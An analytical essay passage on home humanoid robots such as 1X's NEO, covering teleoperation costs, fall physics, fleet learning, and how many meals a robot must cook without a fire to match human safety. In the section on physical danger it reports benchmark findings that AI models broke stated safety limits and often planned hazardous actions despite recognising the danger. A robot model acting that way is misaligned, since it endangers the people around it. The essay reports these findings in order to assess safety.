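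These controls are useful, but some limit what the robot can do. An owner who closes the bedroom to operators can't get their help with making the bed. Blurring hides a face but not a letter on the table or a bottle of pills. The lights on the robot's head only warn visitors who know what they mean, and a child or a cleaner may never have agreed to be seen by an operator. Waymo's remote staff look mostly at public streets, so privacy is much less of a problem in their work.

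### Staffing 10,000 robots

Waymo has one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars, but a NEO operator can control only one robot at a time. The table compares two request rates for a fleet of 10,000 robots, assuming each session lasts an hour, an operator spends 30 hours a week in sessions, and operator time costs $25 an hour.

| | One session a week per robot | One session a day per robot |
|---|---|---|
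| Operator hours per week | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Operators at work at once, on average | 60 | 417 |
| Operators at work at once if half the sessions fall between 5 and 9 p.m. | 179 | 1,250 |
| Operators employed | 333 | 2,333 |
| Cost per robot per month | $108 | $760 |

At Waymo's ratio, 10,000 machines would need about 233 people on duty. Weekly sessions would need fewer, because most of the robots would have nobody helping them at any given time. Daily sessions would need far more people and would cost more than the whole $499 subscription. Scheduling gives 1X one advantage over Waymo. When operators are busy, 1X can offer customers a later time, whereas a car stuck at a dark traffic light needs an answer immediately.

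The slower the operator works, the more 1X pays in wages for each hour of housework it saves the owner. If an operator needs two hours to do through NEO what the owner could do in one, each hour saved costs 1X $50 in wages. In a survey of US consumers cited by 辰聪, 61% said they would pay at most $14 for each hour of housework a robot saved them.

华尔街见闻's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* concludes that NEO's success depends on how quickly the need for human help falls. The Japanese investor SoftBank was in talks in August to buy most of 1X at a valuation of about $6 billion, according to The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X*. 1X wants to be able to build 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. To support ten times as many robots with the same staff, it would have to cut the help each robot needs to a tenth of the current level.

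Operators are also too slow to prevent accidents. Suppose the connection adds 0.2 seconds and the operator takes 1.1 seconds to react, at the fast end of the range for drivers in the Cruise analysis. At its normal walking speed of 1.4 meters a second, NEO would travel about 1.8 meters before it began to respond, enough to cross many kitchens. The robot therefore has to protect people by itself, even when an operator controls its arms. 1X runs NEO's safety-critical functions on a computer inside the robot, so network delays don't slow them down.

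### Why a walking robot can't simply stop

A car that brakes to a stop stays upright even if its power fails, but a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints. If it loses power mid-step, it may fall on someone beside it.

The energy of a fall is mgh, where m is the robot's mass, g is gravity (9.81 meters per second squared) and h is how far its center of mass drops. If we treat the robot as a uniform pole of NEO's height, 1.68 meters, its center of mass drops 0.84 meters.

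| Falling robot | Energy of the fall | Height from which a 10-kilogram weight would hit as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kg, like NEO | 247 joules | 2.5 meters |
| 30 kg, carrying 25 kg at waist height | 453 joules | 4.6 meters |
| 70 kg | 577 joules | 5.9 meters |

NEO's low weight cuts the energy of a fall by more than half, though carrying its maximum load adds most of that back. The top of the pole hits the floor at √(3gL), where L is its length, or about 7 meters a second (16 miles an hour), whether the pole weighs 30 kilograms or 70. A fall from a five-degree tilt takes about 1.2 seconds, so a remote operator would barely have time to notice it.

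In a September 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, advised people to stay at least three meters away from full-size walking robots. He argued that these robots use powerful motors to stay balanced, so their legs can still be moving fast and hit hard when they fall. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and its center of mass drops twice as far, so its fall has 16 times the energy. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but that doesn't change the physics.

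1X's design addresses part of this warning. NEO is lighter than most robots of its height, and its light limbs carry less energy when they swing. Its soft body spreads a blow over a longer distance. If padding lets a body stop over three centimeters instead of one, the average force falls by two-thirds. But if a person absorbed the whole fall of a 30-kilogram robot over three centimeters, the average force would still be about 8,200 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car. Most falls would be less direct, and the floor or furniture would take much of the energy, but a toddler sitting on the floor could still be badly hurt.

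Being light also makes NEO less stable. When a robot pulls a door toward itself, the door pulls the robot forward. If NEO's toes reach 12 centimeters in front of its center of mass and it doesn't lean back, a steady pull of about 35 newtons (8 pounds) at a height of one meter will tip it over. A 70-kilogram robot in the same stance could withstand 82 newtons. NEO's low weight may be part of why it struggled with the refrigerator, although an awkward operator could have caused the same trouble.

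Rare falls would add up across a fleet. If each of 10,000 robots fell once a year, there would be about 27 falls a day. If someone were within reach in one in 50 falls, about 200 people a year would be at risk of being hit.

Wheels are more dependable. A robot with a wide, heavy base can lock its wheels and stand still without power, which gives it a fallback stop much like a car's. 1X's earlier robot, EVE, had two arms on a wheeled base. But wheels can't climb ordinary stairs, and a base wide enough to be stable may not fit through a cramped room. According to 辰聪, the narrowest gap between the bed and wardrobe in most Chinese homes is 60 centimeters.

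An owner can also follow Brooks's advice by letting NEO work only when nobody is home. 1X suggests scheduling chores and coming back to a cleaner house, and operators would also see less of the family this way. That would work for laundry and tidying, but not for helping an older person out of a chair, because the person has to be close enough for the robot to hit them if it falls.

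## Sergey Levine's argument that home robots will spread faster than driverless cars

Sergey Levine, a robotics professor at UC Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks household robots can avoid much of the delay that driverless cars had. He gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. When Patel pressed him for a date, Levine gave a median estimate of five years, or 2030, for robots that can run a household by themselves. That is far more demanding than the three chores in Figure's test. The owner would tell the robot once when to have dinner ready and which day to do the laundry, and the robot would then run the house for six months or a year.

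Levine cares less about that date than about when robots begin doing useful work for customers, because they can then learn from that work. He hoped this would take one or two years, but it took about five months. By February 2026, robots running his company's software were folding laundry in a San Francisco laundromat and packing warehouse orders.

Levine gives four reasons why home robots needn't spread as slowly as driverless cars. Software recognizes things far better than it did in 2009, when Google began its driverless car project. Robots can correct many household mistakes and learn from them. They can start with a narrow job and a person nearby. Language and vision models also give robots some common sense about dangers they have never experienced.

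Levine compares this with how children learn. Nobody would let a five-year-old drive, or let a teenager learn to drive alone. But many parents would let a child wash the dishes without an adult standing by, even though dishes can break.

Levine calls handling objects "a much, much harder problem" than driving in some ways, and he accepts that some chores are safety-critical. He also says that nobody knows how much data the robots will need.

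### Better perception

According to Levine, engineers in 2009 could build a perception system that gave a very good demo but stopped working when they tried it more widely. He is right that this has changed. Figure's robots couldn't have folded unfamiliar towels in unfamiliar homes with 2009 software.

But cars have benefited from the same progress, and Waymo still had to take its cars off freeways in November 2026. In the school bus failures of 2025, the cars detected the bus but prioritized the wrong rule. Better perception should get robots through the early stages faster than cars, but it won't prevent mistakes of that kind.

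Robots also have to touch things, which cars are built to avoid. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control a whole humanoid (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). According to company figures reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in with the same hand. The bulb is equally easy to see in both cases, but screwing it in means holding it straight while turning it.

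### Which mistakes a household can put right

Levine's point about correctable mistakes is true of some chores and false of others. The table sorts six of them.

| Chore | Will someone notice a mistake? | Can someone undo it? | Does it harm only property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Yes, at once | Yes | Yes |
| Washing clothes | Often only when the load comes out | Not if a sweater has shrunk | Almost always |
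| Tidying toys | Usually, but a small piece can stay hidden | Usually | Not if a baby finds the piece |
| Washing dishes | A broken plate, yes; a sliver of glass, perhaps not | A dirty plate, yes; a broken one, no | Usually |
| Cooking dinner | Burnt food, yes; undercooked chicken, often not | Not once people have eaten it | No |
| Helping a frail person stand up | Yes | Often not | No |

Only folding towels gets a clear yes in every column. Washing dishes comes close, because most people would accept having to replace a plate. A robot that washes 20 dishes a day and breaks one in 1,000 will break about seven a year. A robot that helps a frail person to their feet six times a day and fails at the same rate will fail about twice a year, and either failure could break the person's hip.

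The child at the sink also has advantages that a robot may lack. Parents can keep the sharp knives out of the sink, and a child who breaks a glass will usually call somebody.

Whether anyone notices a mistake matters for learning as well as for safety. If a robot serves undercooked chicken and its owner rates the meal a success, training on that meal will make the robot more likely to undercook chicken again.

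### How robots learn from their own attempts

Physical Intelligence has put this part of Levine's argument into practice with a method called Recap, described in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). A robot attempts a chore many times, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct a mistake.

From these attempts, a second model learns to estimate how many more steps the robot needs to finish. The method then scores each stretch of the robot's work by how much better or worse it went than expected:

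A = (steps left before) − (steps left after) − (steps taken)

If the robot had an estimated 100 steps left and, ten steps later, has 70 left, the score is +20. If it drops the shirt and has 130 left instead, the score is −40. A failed attempt brings a large penalty. The robot's software trains on both good and bad stretches, each labeled as such, and when the robot goes to work it is told to act in the good way. Corrections by an operator always count as good, which assumes the operator was right.

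On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours nonstop. The team also tested whether the method could remove a specific fault by laying out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it collar down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without operator corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

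Halving the failure rate adds about a third of a nine. Going from 90% to 99.9% would take nearly seven halvings, and each would be harder than the last because there would be fewer failures to learn from. At 90% success, 600 attempts include about 60 failures. At 99.9%, they will probably include at most one, and a team would need about 60,000 attempts to collect 60 failures.

A large fleet could supply them, which is why Levine stresses getting robots into use. If 10,000 robots each did the chore once a day, they would make 60,000 attempts in six days. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides some evidence that pooling data across robots works. After 96 robots shared their recordings, failures at packaging phones fell from 25 in 120 trials to two, raising the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The team ran the trials on robots that had not collected any of the training data. Success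 rates on the five tasks it tested ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. With only 120 trials, however, the true failure rate for phone packaging could still be as high as 6%.

These gains can also carry over from separate specialist models to a single general one. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a general model trained partly on recordings from Recap matched the specialists' success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) proposes a method for improving a general model from a fleet's experience without making it less general, but describes this as an open problem.

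A single fault can take surprisingly few corrections to fix. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Levine's colleague Tobi Springenberg recalls a robot that pressed down ground coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. Between 30 and 50 corrected attempts made it gentler. Springenberg said these corrections didn't also make the robot better at folding boxes, so for now each kind of mistake has to be corrected separately.

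In the worked example with 10,000 types of situation, the rarest type comes up once in about 98,000 encounters, so collecting 30 examples of it would take nearly three million encounters. A fleet of 10,000 robots with ten encounters a day each would collect them in a month. This strongly supports Levine's argument when mistakes do little harm, such as misfolding a crumpled shirt, because robots can learn from them quickly. But if the rare situation is a toddler reaching for the knife the robot has just put down, nobody would let robots get it wrong 30 times first, so they need another source of knowledge for dangerous situations.

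### Starting small, with a person nearby

Levine expects a robot's job to grow with its abilities, for example from making coffee to running the coffee shop. A robot can do one chore and leave the rest to people. Waymo also started small, in a few places, but even there its cars had to handle whatever happened on the road.

However, a home is unpredictable even for a robot that only folds towels, because the robot will share the room with children, pets and visitors. Another colleague of Levine's, Karol Hausman, told Sequoia Capital that homes may not be among the best places to deploy robots yet, because they require so much generalization and raise safety and privacy concerns. He said the same about tasks where a failure could be catastrophic.

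The company's partners have therefore gathered much of their experience in businesses, where people are ready to help. Physical Intelligence (2026) reported results from two of them. Weave's robots fold laundry in the laundromat, and remote workers step in when a fold goes wrong. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's early training halved interventions per load and cut repeated failures to grasp a garment by 42%. Ultra's warehouse robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

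RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for Weave, measured as a share of working time. Such a robot needs a person for about five minutes in every hour, so one remote worker could look after at most 12 robots, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. That is much better than 1X's arrangement, in which an operator controls one robot for a whole session.

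Helpers can also teach a robot by talking to it instead of controlling its arms. Levine says that once an earlier model was good enough, his team improved it by standing next to the robot and telling it what to do. The team also asked a robot running π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task it had no demonstrations of. The robot did part of the job after a few failed attempts but didn't finish. It did much better when someone talked it through each step, and after several sessions the team used the instructions to train it to do the job without coaching.

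Businesses are a good place for robots to learn to handle cloth and cardboard. But recordings from a laundromat won't contain many of the situations that make homes dangerous, because laundromats have few crawling babies and no bathtubs.

### What models know about physical danger

Common sense is supposed to fill this gap. Levine's example is a sign warning of a slippery floor. A language model can predict what might happen to someone who walks past it, even if no robot has ever slipped there. If that works for household hazards in general, robots won't have to learn about each one by causing an accident.

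Google DeepMind has built a series of tests called ASIMOV to measure this ability, starting with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which draws on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. In one case, a three-year-old has put a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge how severe it could be and predict what a proposed action would do.

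The three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average when they read a description of the scene. They were less reliable at the things a robot needs most, with best scores of 74% for predicting whether an action would make an injury more or less likely and 66% for judging how severe the injury could be after the action. When the models watched a video instead, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points lower and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower.

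The models did worst when they had to stay within a robot's limits. Each model received a picture and a rule, such as a 20-kilogram lifting limit, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Even the best model broke the rule 38.6% of the time. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones on the tests, which matters because a robot needs quick answers and may have to run its model on board.

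Newer models are much better at following such rules. The table gives scores that Google DeepMind published in July 2026 for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work and leaves the movements to other software. Its predecessor, ER 1.6, had come out only that April.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within one meter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
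| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

This rapid progress supports Levine's argument, but accuracy is still between one nine (90%) and two (99%). A robot that misjudges 7% of approaches will average more than one mistake a day if people come close to it 20 times a day. Some of these mistakes may be needless stops, and a robot that checks repeatedly has more than one chance to notice a person.

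A model can also recognize a hazard and still go ahead. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that many agents perceive dangers but still don't make safe plans. In an older test it describes, the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of plainly hazardous tasks. Google DeepMind's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is aimed at this problem. According to Parada, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts which tasks are impossible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Utomo notes that the launch announcement gave no scores for it.

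Hospital records are a good source of rare dangers, but they describe accidents that people have had without robots, so they contain little about accidents a robot might cause, such as a humanoid losing its balance while carrying soup. Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes have the same gap.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read strictly, this rules out even washing dishes, since a robot could break them. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that the feature that stops a robot when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Terms like these partly protect the company from lawsuits, but they also mean that a robot maker can't rely on the model's common sense as its only safeguard.

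### Gary Marcus and the edge cases of the home

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that domestic robots and driverless cars share a problem. Learned systems work well when the world resembles their training data, he writes in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, but nobody can list all the ways the world might differ from that data. A person who has seen few parades can still work out that they should stop and wait when a street is full of people. Marcus made this case in a 2016 interview, and in 2023, after a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete, he predicted "a zillion" edge cases for humanoid robots.

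Homes strengthen Levine's argument in one respect. Roads have standard signs, painted lanes and licensed drivers, but kitchens have no common layout. A household robot also has to do hundreds of different jobs there, while a car only has to drive.

Levine would probably reply that models no longer need an example of everything, because they combine things they have learned separately. He mentions a laundry robot that accidentally picked up two shirts. When the second shirt got in the way, the robot put it back in the bin, although nobody had planned to teach it that. The air fryer is another example. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found only two similar recordings of its own, both of a robot closing or moving an air fryer's basket, plus some from a public dataset.

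Later evidence has weakened Marcus's 2016 complaint that such systems "are just memorizing things". His prediction that new edge cases would keep turning up has held up much better. Springenberg says a robot that built chocolate boxes well had trouble with a new shipment of cardboard because the perforations were poorly cut and the sheets stuck together. More training taught it to separate them, but he still sees "a really, really long tail of things that can go wrong".

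This disagreement is mainly about harm. Levine's method of fixing surprises one by one is good enough for a robot that folds boxes, because even endless surprises waste only some time and cardboard. A robot that is lifting a person or cooking may injure somebody the first time it encounters a surprise. Waymo got its rate of injury crashes below that of human drivers without mastering every edge case, but only after well over a decade of work on a single task.

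### John Wentworth and the value of the last few percent

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment, raises a different objection. He imagines a car that needs a human driver to prevent an accident on one trip in 100. Since nobody knows which trip it will be, every trip still needs a driver. Wentworth guesses that such a car would deliver less than 10% of the value of a fully driverless one, and perhaps less than 1%, because most of the value comes from freeing up people's time.

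He had seen this happen at a mortgage startup. His team could automate about 90% of the conditions for approving a loan, but most loans had at least one odd feature, such as alimony income or an unfinished roof repair. If a person had to look at the file, the company could not offer instant approval. If a loan had ten conditions, each with an independent 90% chance of being routine, only 35% of loans would need no human review.

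The same calculation applies to a robot with ten chores a day. At 90% success, it will need help on about two days in three. At 99%, it will need help about every ten days. At 99.9%, it will need help about every hundred days, which is still about twice during the six months that Levine wants it to run the house alone.

Levine answers that a robot and a person together do better than either alone. He compares robots to coding assistants, which began by completing single functions and took on more as they improved. Google DeepMind's figures partly support this. When ER 2 planned a task and a human operator carried it out through the robot, the pair scored 74%, compared with 60% when robot software carried it out. But in a home, the helper is often the owner, whose time the robot is supposed to save. If folding the laundry would take the owner half an hour, and the owner instead spends five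 minutes refolding what the robot folded badly, the robot has saved 25 minutes. If the owner has to watch the robot the whole time, it saves no time even if it folds everything well.

Wentworth accepts that his argument fails where one person can look after many machines. He thinks looking after many machines is difficult when help has to arrive within seconds, or when the helper needs to know everything that happened beforehand. Folding towels meets neither condition, because a badly folded towel can wait until evening, but cooking and helping someone out of a chair often meet both.

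The two men disagree about usefulness, and each is probably right about different chores. Robots that fold, sort and pack are already worth paying for if a remote worker can step in when needed, and they may well spread faster than driverless cars did. Levine's five-year estimate is for a robot that runs the whole house, which includes chores where the remote worker's help would come too late. A family would benefit most from a robot that can lift a frail parent when nobody else is home, but a fall would also do the most harm then.

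## How many meals a robot must cook to be shown as safe as a person

A robot that runs a household for months, as Levine imagines, will have to cook. Cooking causes nearly half of the home fires reported in the US, so there are good national figures on the harm people do at the stove. With these figures, we can ask how long a robot would have to cook without an accident to show that it is no more dangerous than a person. Kalra and Paddock of RAND asked the same question about cars.

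### The human rate per meal

*Home Cooking Fires* (Hall and McGree, 2023), a National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) report, gives yearly averages of 158,400 reported home cooking fires, 470 deaths and 4,150 injuries for 2017 to 2021. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Cooking Fire Trends (2014-2023)* estimates 167,800 fires, 125 deaths and 2,500 injuries for 2023. The agency's *Statistics* attributes 46.7% of 343,000 residential fires in 2024 to cooking, or about 160,000. The three fire counts are similar, so the number of fires is fairly certain.

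The number of deaths is much less certain. The Fire Administration's average for 2017 to 2021 is 153 deaths a year, about a third of NFPA's for the same years, even though the Fire Administration counts more fires. The two organizations must be classifying fatal fires differently. We can use the Fire Administration's figure for a low estimate and NFPA's for a high one.

Nobody counts home-cooked meals, so we have to estimate them from surveys. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *2024 Residential Energy Consumption Survey (RECS) Housing Characteristics Data* (2026), people lived in 132.5 million US homes as their main residence in 2024. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *In 2020, most U.S. households prepared at least one hot meal* (2022) reports that 79% of households cooked a hot meal at least once a day. If those households cooked exactly one a day and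 the others never cooked, the yearly total would be

132.5 million × 0.79 × 365 ≈ 38 billion meals

The same survey found that 89% of households had a range, meaning a cooktop attached to an oven. They used the cooktop eight times a week and the oven three times. If each use was a separate meal, the total would be

132.5 million × 0.89 × 11 × 365/7 ≈ 68 billion meals

People answered the survey during the pandemic, when they probably ate at home more than they do now. The low estimate of the human accident rate is the smaller number of accidents divided by the larger number of meals, and the high estimate is the larger number of accidents divided by the smaller number of meals.

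| Harm from cooking fires | Number per year | Low estimate of the human rate | High estimate of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fires | 158,400 to 167,800 | One per 430,000 meals | One per 230,000 meals |
| Injuries | 2,500 to 4,150 | One per 27 million | One per 9.2 million |
| Deaths | 125 to 470 | One per 540 million | One per 81 million |

People rarely start kitchen fires. Someone who cooked once a day would have a reported fire about once every 600 to 1,200 years.

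### How long a clean run would take

The 3/r rule derived earlier for cars also applies to cooking. If people average one accident every N meals, a robot must cook 3N meals without an accident to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. The table assumes each robot cooks once a day.

| Claim: no worse than people on | Meals without an incident | 1,000 robots | 10,000 robots | 1 million robots |
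|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fires | 680,000 to 1.3 million | 1.9 to 3.5 years | 68 to 128 days | About a day |
| Injuries | 28 to 81 million | 76 to 220 years | 7.6 to 22 years | 28 to 81 days |
| Deaths | 240 million to 1.6 billion | 670 to 4,400 years | 67 to 440 years | 8 months to 4.4 years |

Customers reserved 10,000 NEOs in the first five days. A fleet of that size could support a claim about fires within about four months, but a claim about deaths would take at least 67 years.

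RAND's figure for cars, 275 million miles without a death, falls within the range for meals. But a car accumulates miles much faster than a household robot accumulates meals. In June 2026, Waymo's fleet of about 3,900 cars was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 150 miles per car per day. A robot that cooks once a day would need about five months to cook 150 meals.

As with cars, even a robot safer than people could easily fail the test. One with a tenth of the human fire rate would fail about one time in four.

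Passing the fire test wouldn't show that a robot is less likely than a person to kill someone. An earlier NFPA report, *Home Cooking Fires* (Ahrens, 2020), noted that the vast majority of reported cooking fires are small. A robot's fires might not be, particularly if it cooks while the family is asleep or for someone who can't get out of bed. If it started a third as many fires as people do but each was ten times as likely to kill, it would cause more than three times as many deaths.

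### Problems with counting meals

Many cooking fires go unreported. *Home Cooking Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) names cooking as the leading cause of both reported and unreported home fires. A person who puts a lid on a burning pan may tell nobody, whereas a robot's cameras would probably record the fire. If people had ten unreported fires for every reported one, a robot that had as many fires as people but logged all of them would look 11 times as dangerous. A fair comparison would count only fires that the fire department attended. Even then, a robot that automatically called the fire department would raise its own count, although calling is the right response.

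Software updates are a bigger obstacle for small fleets. If 10,000 robots receive an update every 30 days, each version cooks 300,000 meals. Having no fires in that many meals shows only that the rate is below ten fires per million meals, which is two to four times the human rate. To count meals cooked by earlier versions, the company would have to show that the update left the cooking unchanged, and Waymo's school bus fault shows how hard that can be. A million robots would cook 30 million meals between updates, enough to test the fire rate but not the death rate.

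The human death rate may also keep falling. The Fire Administration counted 250 deaths in 2014 and 125 in 2023. If people cooked about as much in both years, showing that a robot is as safe as a person now takes roughly twice as many meals without a death as it would have in 2014.

Homes differ from one another more than roads do. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects among the difficulties. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in building systems that learn from each failure. iMerit sells data services, so it benefits if robot makers believe they are behind, but his description of homes is hard to dispute.

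Even the type of stove could distort a test. About 38% of US households cook with gas, but 70% of those in California do, according to the Energy Information Administration. Suppose a robot starts fires a tenth as often as people do on gas stoves, where it can see the flame, and three times as often on other stoves. Across the country, it would start nearly twice as many fires as people. But if its maker tested it only in homes with gas stoves, it would pass about three times in four.

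An owner standing nearby can hide a robot's mistakes by correcting them. Suppose a robot left alone would start five times as many fires as a person, but its owner prevents nine in ten of them by turning off the burner in time. The recorded fire rate would be half the human rate. Once the owner trusted the robot enough to leave the room, the rate would rise tenfold with no change in the software. The company therefore needs to record every intervention and test the robot without a helper before making any claim about how safely it cooks alone.

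Robots should avoid some of the mistakes people make. Unattended equipment was a factor in a quarter of reported cooking fires from 2020 to 2024, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *NFPA: December is a Leading Month for U.S. Home Fires*. The U.S. Fire Administration puts the share at 37% for fires from 2017 to 2019 that spread beyond the pot or pan. A robot that never left a lit burner, but otherwise cooked like a person, would have about 25% fewer fires. That would be worth having, but it is much less than Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes.

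The robot could also lose that advantage through its own mistakes. It might leave the stove to answer the door, or its battery might run out while oil is heating. It might put a plastic bowl on a hot burner, pour water on burning fat or set its fabric suit on fire. People do some of these things too, but nobody knows how often a robot would. The fire figures also leave out scalds, cuts and food poisoning, so a robot that passed every test in the table could still be dangerous in those ways.

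### What an automatic heat cut-off changes

A stove that turns itself off when a pan gets too hot would prevent many fires, whether a person or a robot was cooking. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission lists a 2012 contractor report on a temperature-sensing control of this kind. *Bobtail*, the National Propane Gas Association's newsletter, cites National Fire Protection Association figures that ranges and cooktops were involved in 61% of home cooking fires, 78% of the injuries from those fires and 87% of the deaths.

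If we assume that a cut-off prevents 80% of those fires and the same share of the injuries and deaths, total cooking fires would fall by 49% (0.8 × 61%), injuries by 62% and deaths by 70%. A robot that would otherwise cause twice as many fires, injuries and deaths as people do would then cause about as many fires as people and 39% fewer deaths, without being any better at cooking.

Whether this makes the robot "as safe as a person" depends on which stove the person uses. A family deciding whether to buy a robot and a new stove together can reasonably compare them with the way it cooks now. But if everyone cooked on the new stove, the human death rate would also fall by 70%, and a robot would have to cook between 800 million and 5.3 billion meals without a death to be shown as safe.

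The cut-off also makes safety much quicker to test, because engineers can overheat a pan on purpose as often as they like. Suppose the robot cooks 30,000 meals without letting a pan get dangerously hot. By the 3/r rule, it overheats a pan less than once in 10,000 meals. Engineers then overheat 3,000 pans themselves and the cut-off works every time, so it fails less than once in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, they coincide less than once in ten million meals. We can be at least 90% confident in the combined result, since each estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong.

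For fires from overheated pans, that rate is far below the human rate for all cooking fires. A fleet of 10,000 robots would cook the 30,000 meals in three days. If the robots' fires were also no deadlier than people's, the result would support a claim about deaths from overheated-pan fires without requiring centuries of cooking.

This argument assumes that the robot and the cut-off fail independently, which may not hold. A robot that knocks a pan of oil onto a lit burner can start a fire without any pan overheating, and one that pushes the pan off the sensor may create the danger and disable the cut-off in the same movement. Engineers would have to look for such combinations deliberately, and ovens would need their own protection.

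Cass argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has gone wrong earlier in its decisions. The same is true of a heat cut-off, and that is a reason to install one. Better decisions would reduce how often the robot needs the cut-off, but they are much harder to test than the cut-off itself.

### What the safety standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the main international standard for household robots, ISO 13482, in 2014, before the current generation of humanoids. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the second edition, which covers robots in personal and commercial use, including physical contact with people. It also covers functional safety, which means ensuring that protective functions still work when something fails.

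Voting on ISO's draft of the new edition ran from August to November 2024. ISO registered the final version for approval in July 2025, but it was still awaiting approval in June 2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar by the testing company Intertek, already calls the European version "EN ISO 13482:2026".

ISO is also writing a standard for robots that would lose their balance without power, a danger that NEO's design illustrates. But *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) was only a committee draft in June 2026, and it applies to workplaces that the public can't freely enter. For household robots, it refers readers to ISO 13482. It also leaves out the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as acid or molten metal, and the nearest thing to those in most homes is a pan of hot oil.

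*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer covered standards or cybersecurity. Koetsier expects humanoids to begin working without safety fences within 18 months, before the rules are ready.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, a company must assess a machine's risks and declare that it meets the legal requirements before selling it. Companies usually show this by following a recognized standard. Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* links the new edition to both the current Machinery Directive and Regulation 2023/1230, which is due to replace the directive in January 2027. In the US, a company can generally sell a household robot without government approval. Intertek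 cites UL 3300 as a North American safety standard for service robots, but federal law doesn't generally require home robots to be certified to it.

None of these standards or laws sets a minimum number of meals or requires a company to show that its robot starts no more fires than a person.

### Reporting accidents after sale

US companies must tell the CPSC about serious hazards in their consumer products. In 2026, the CPSC announced that Johnson Health Tech Trading would pay a civil penalty of $16.875 million for failing to immediately report a fall hazard with its treadmills. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, requires manufacturers to notify authorities when they learn that a consumer product has killed someone or seriously harmed their health. If a robot burned down a kitchen, its manufacturer might therefore have to report the fire in either place.

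NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report driverless car crashes whether or not they suspect a defect. A home robot maker has no equivalent duty to report every small fire, fall or burn, and it may decide that a pan fire was the owner's fault rather than a product hazard. Fire department records may not make up for the missing reports, because they may describe an unattended pan without mentioning that a robot put it there.

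Even the reporting rules for cars wouldn't be enough to check a kitchen robot against the human rate per meal, because they don't cover mileage, the equivalent of meals cooked. Outsiders would need to know about every fire and injury, how many meals the robot cooked, how many of those a person supervised, and how often somebody stepped in.

Damage claims may not put much pressure on companies either. The Fire Administration estimates that home cooking fires caused $573 million of damage in 2023, or about one cent per meal. If a robot that cooked once a day were ten times as likely as a person to start a fire, and its fires did as much damage on average, its maker would pay about $30 to $55 a year to cover all the damage, compared with the nearly $6,000 a year that a NEO subscription brings in.
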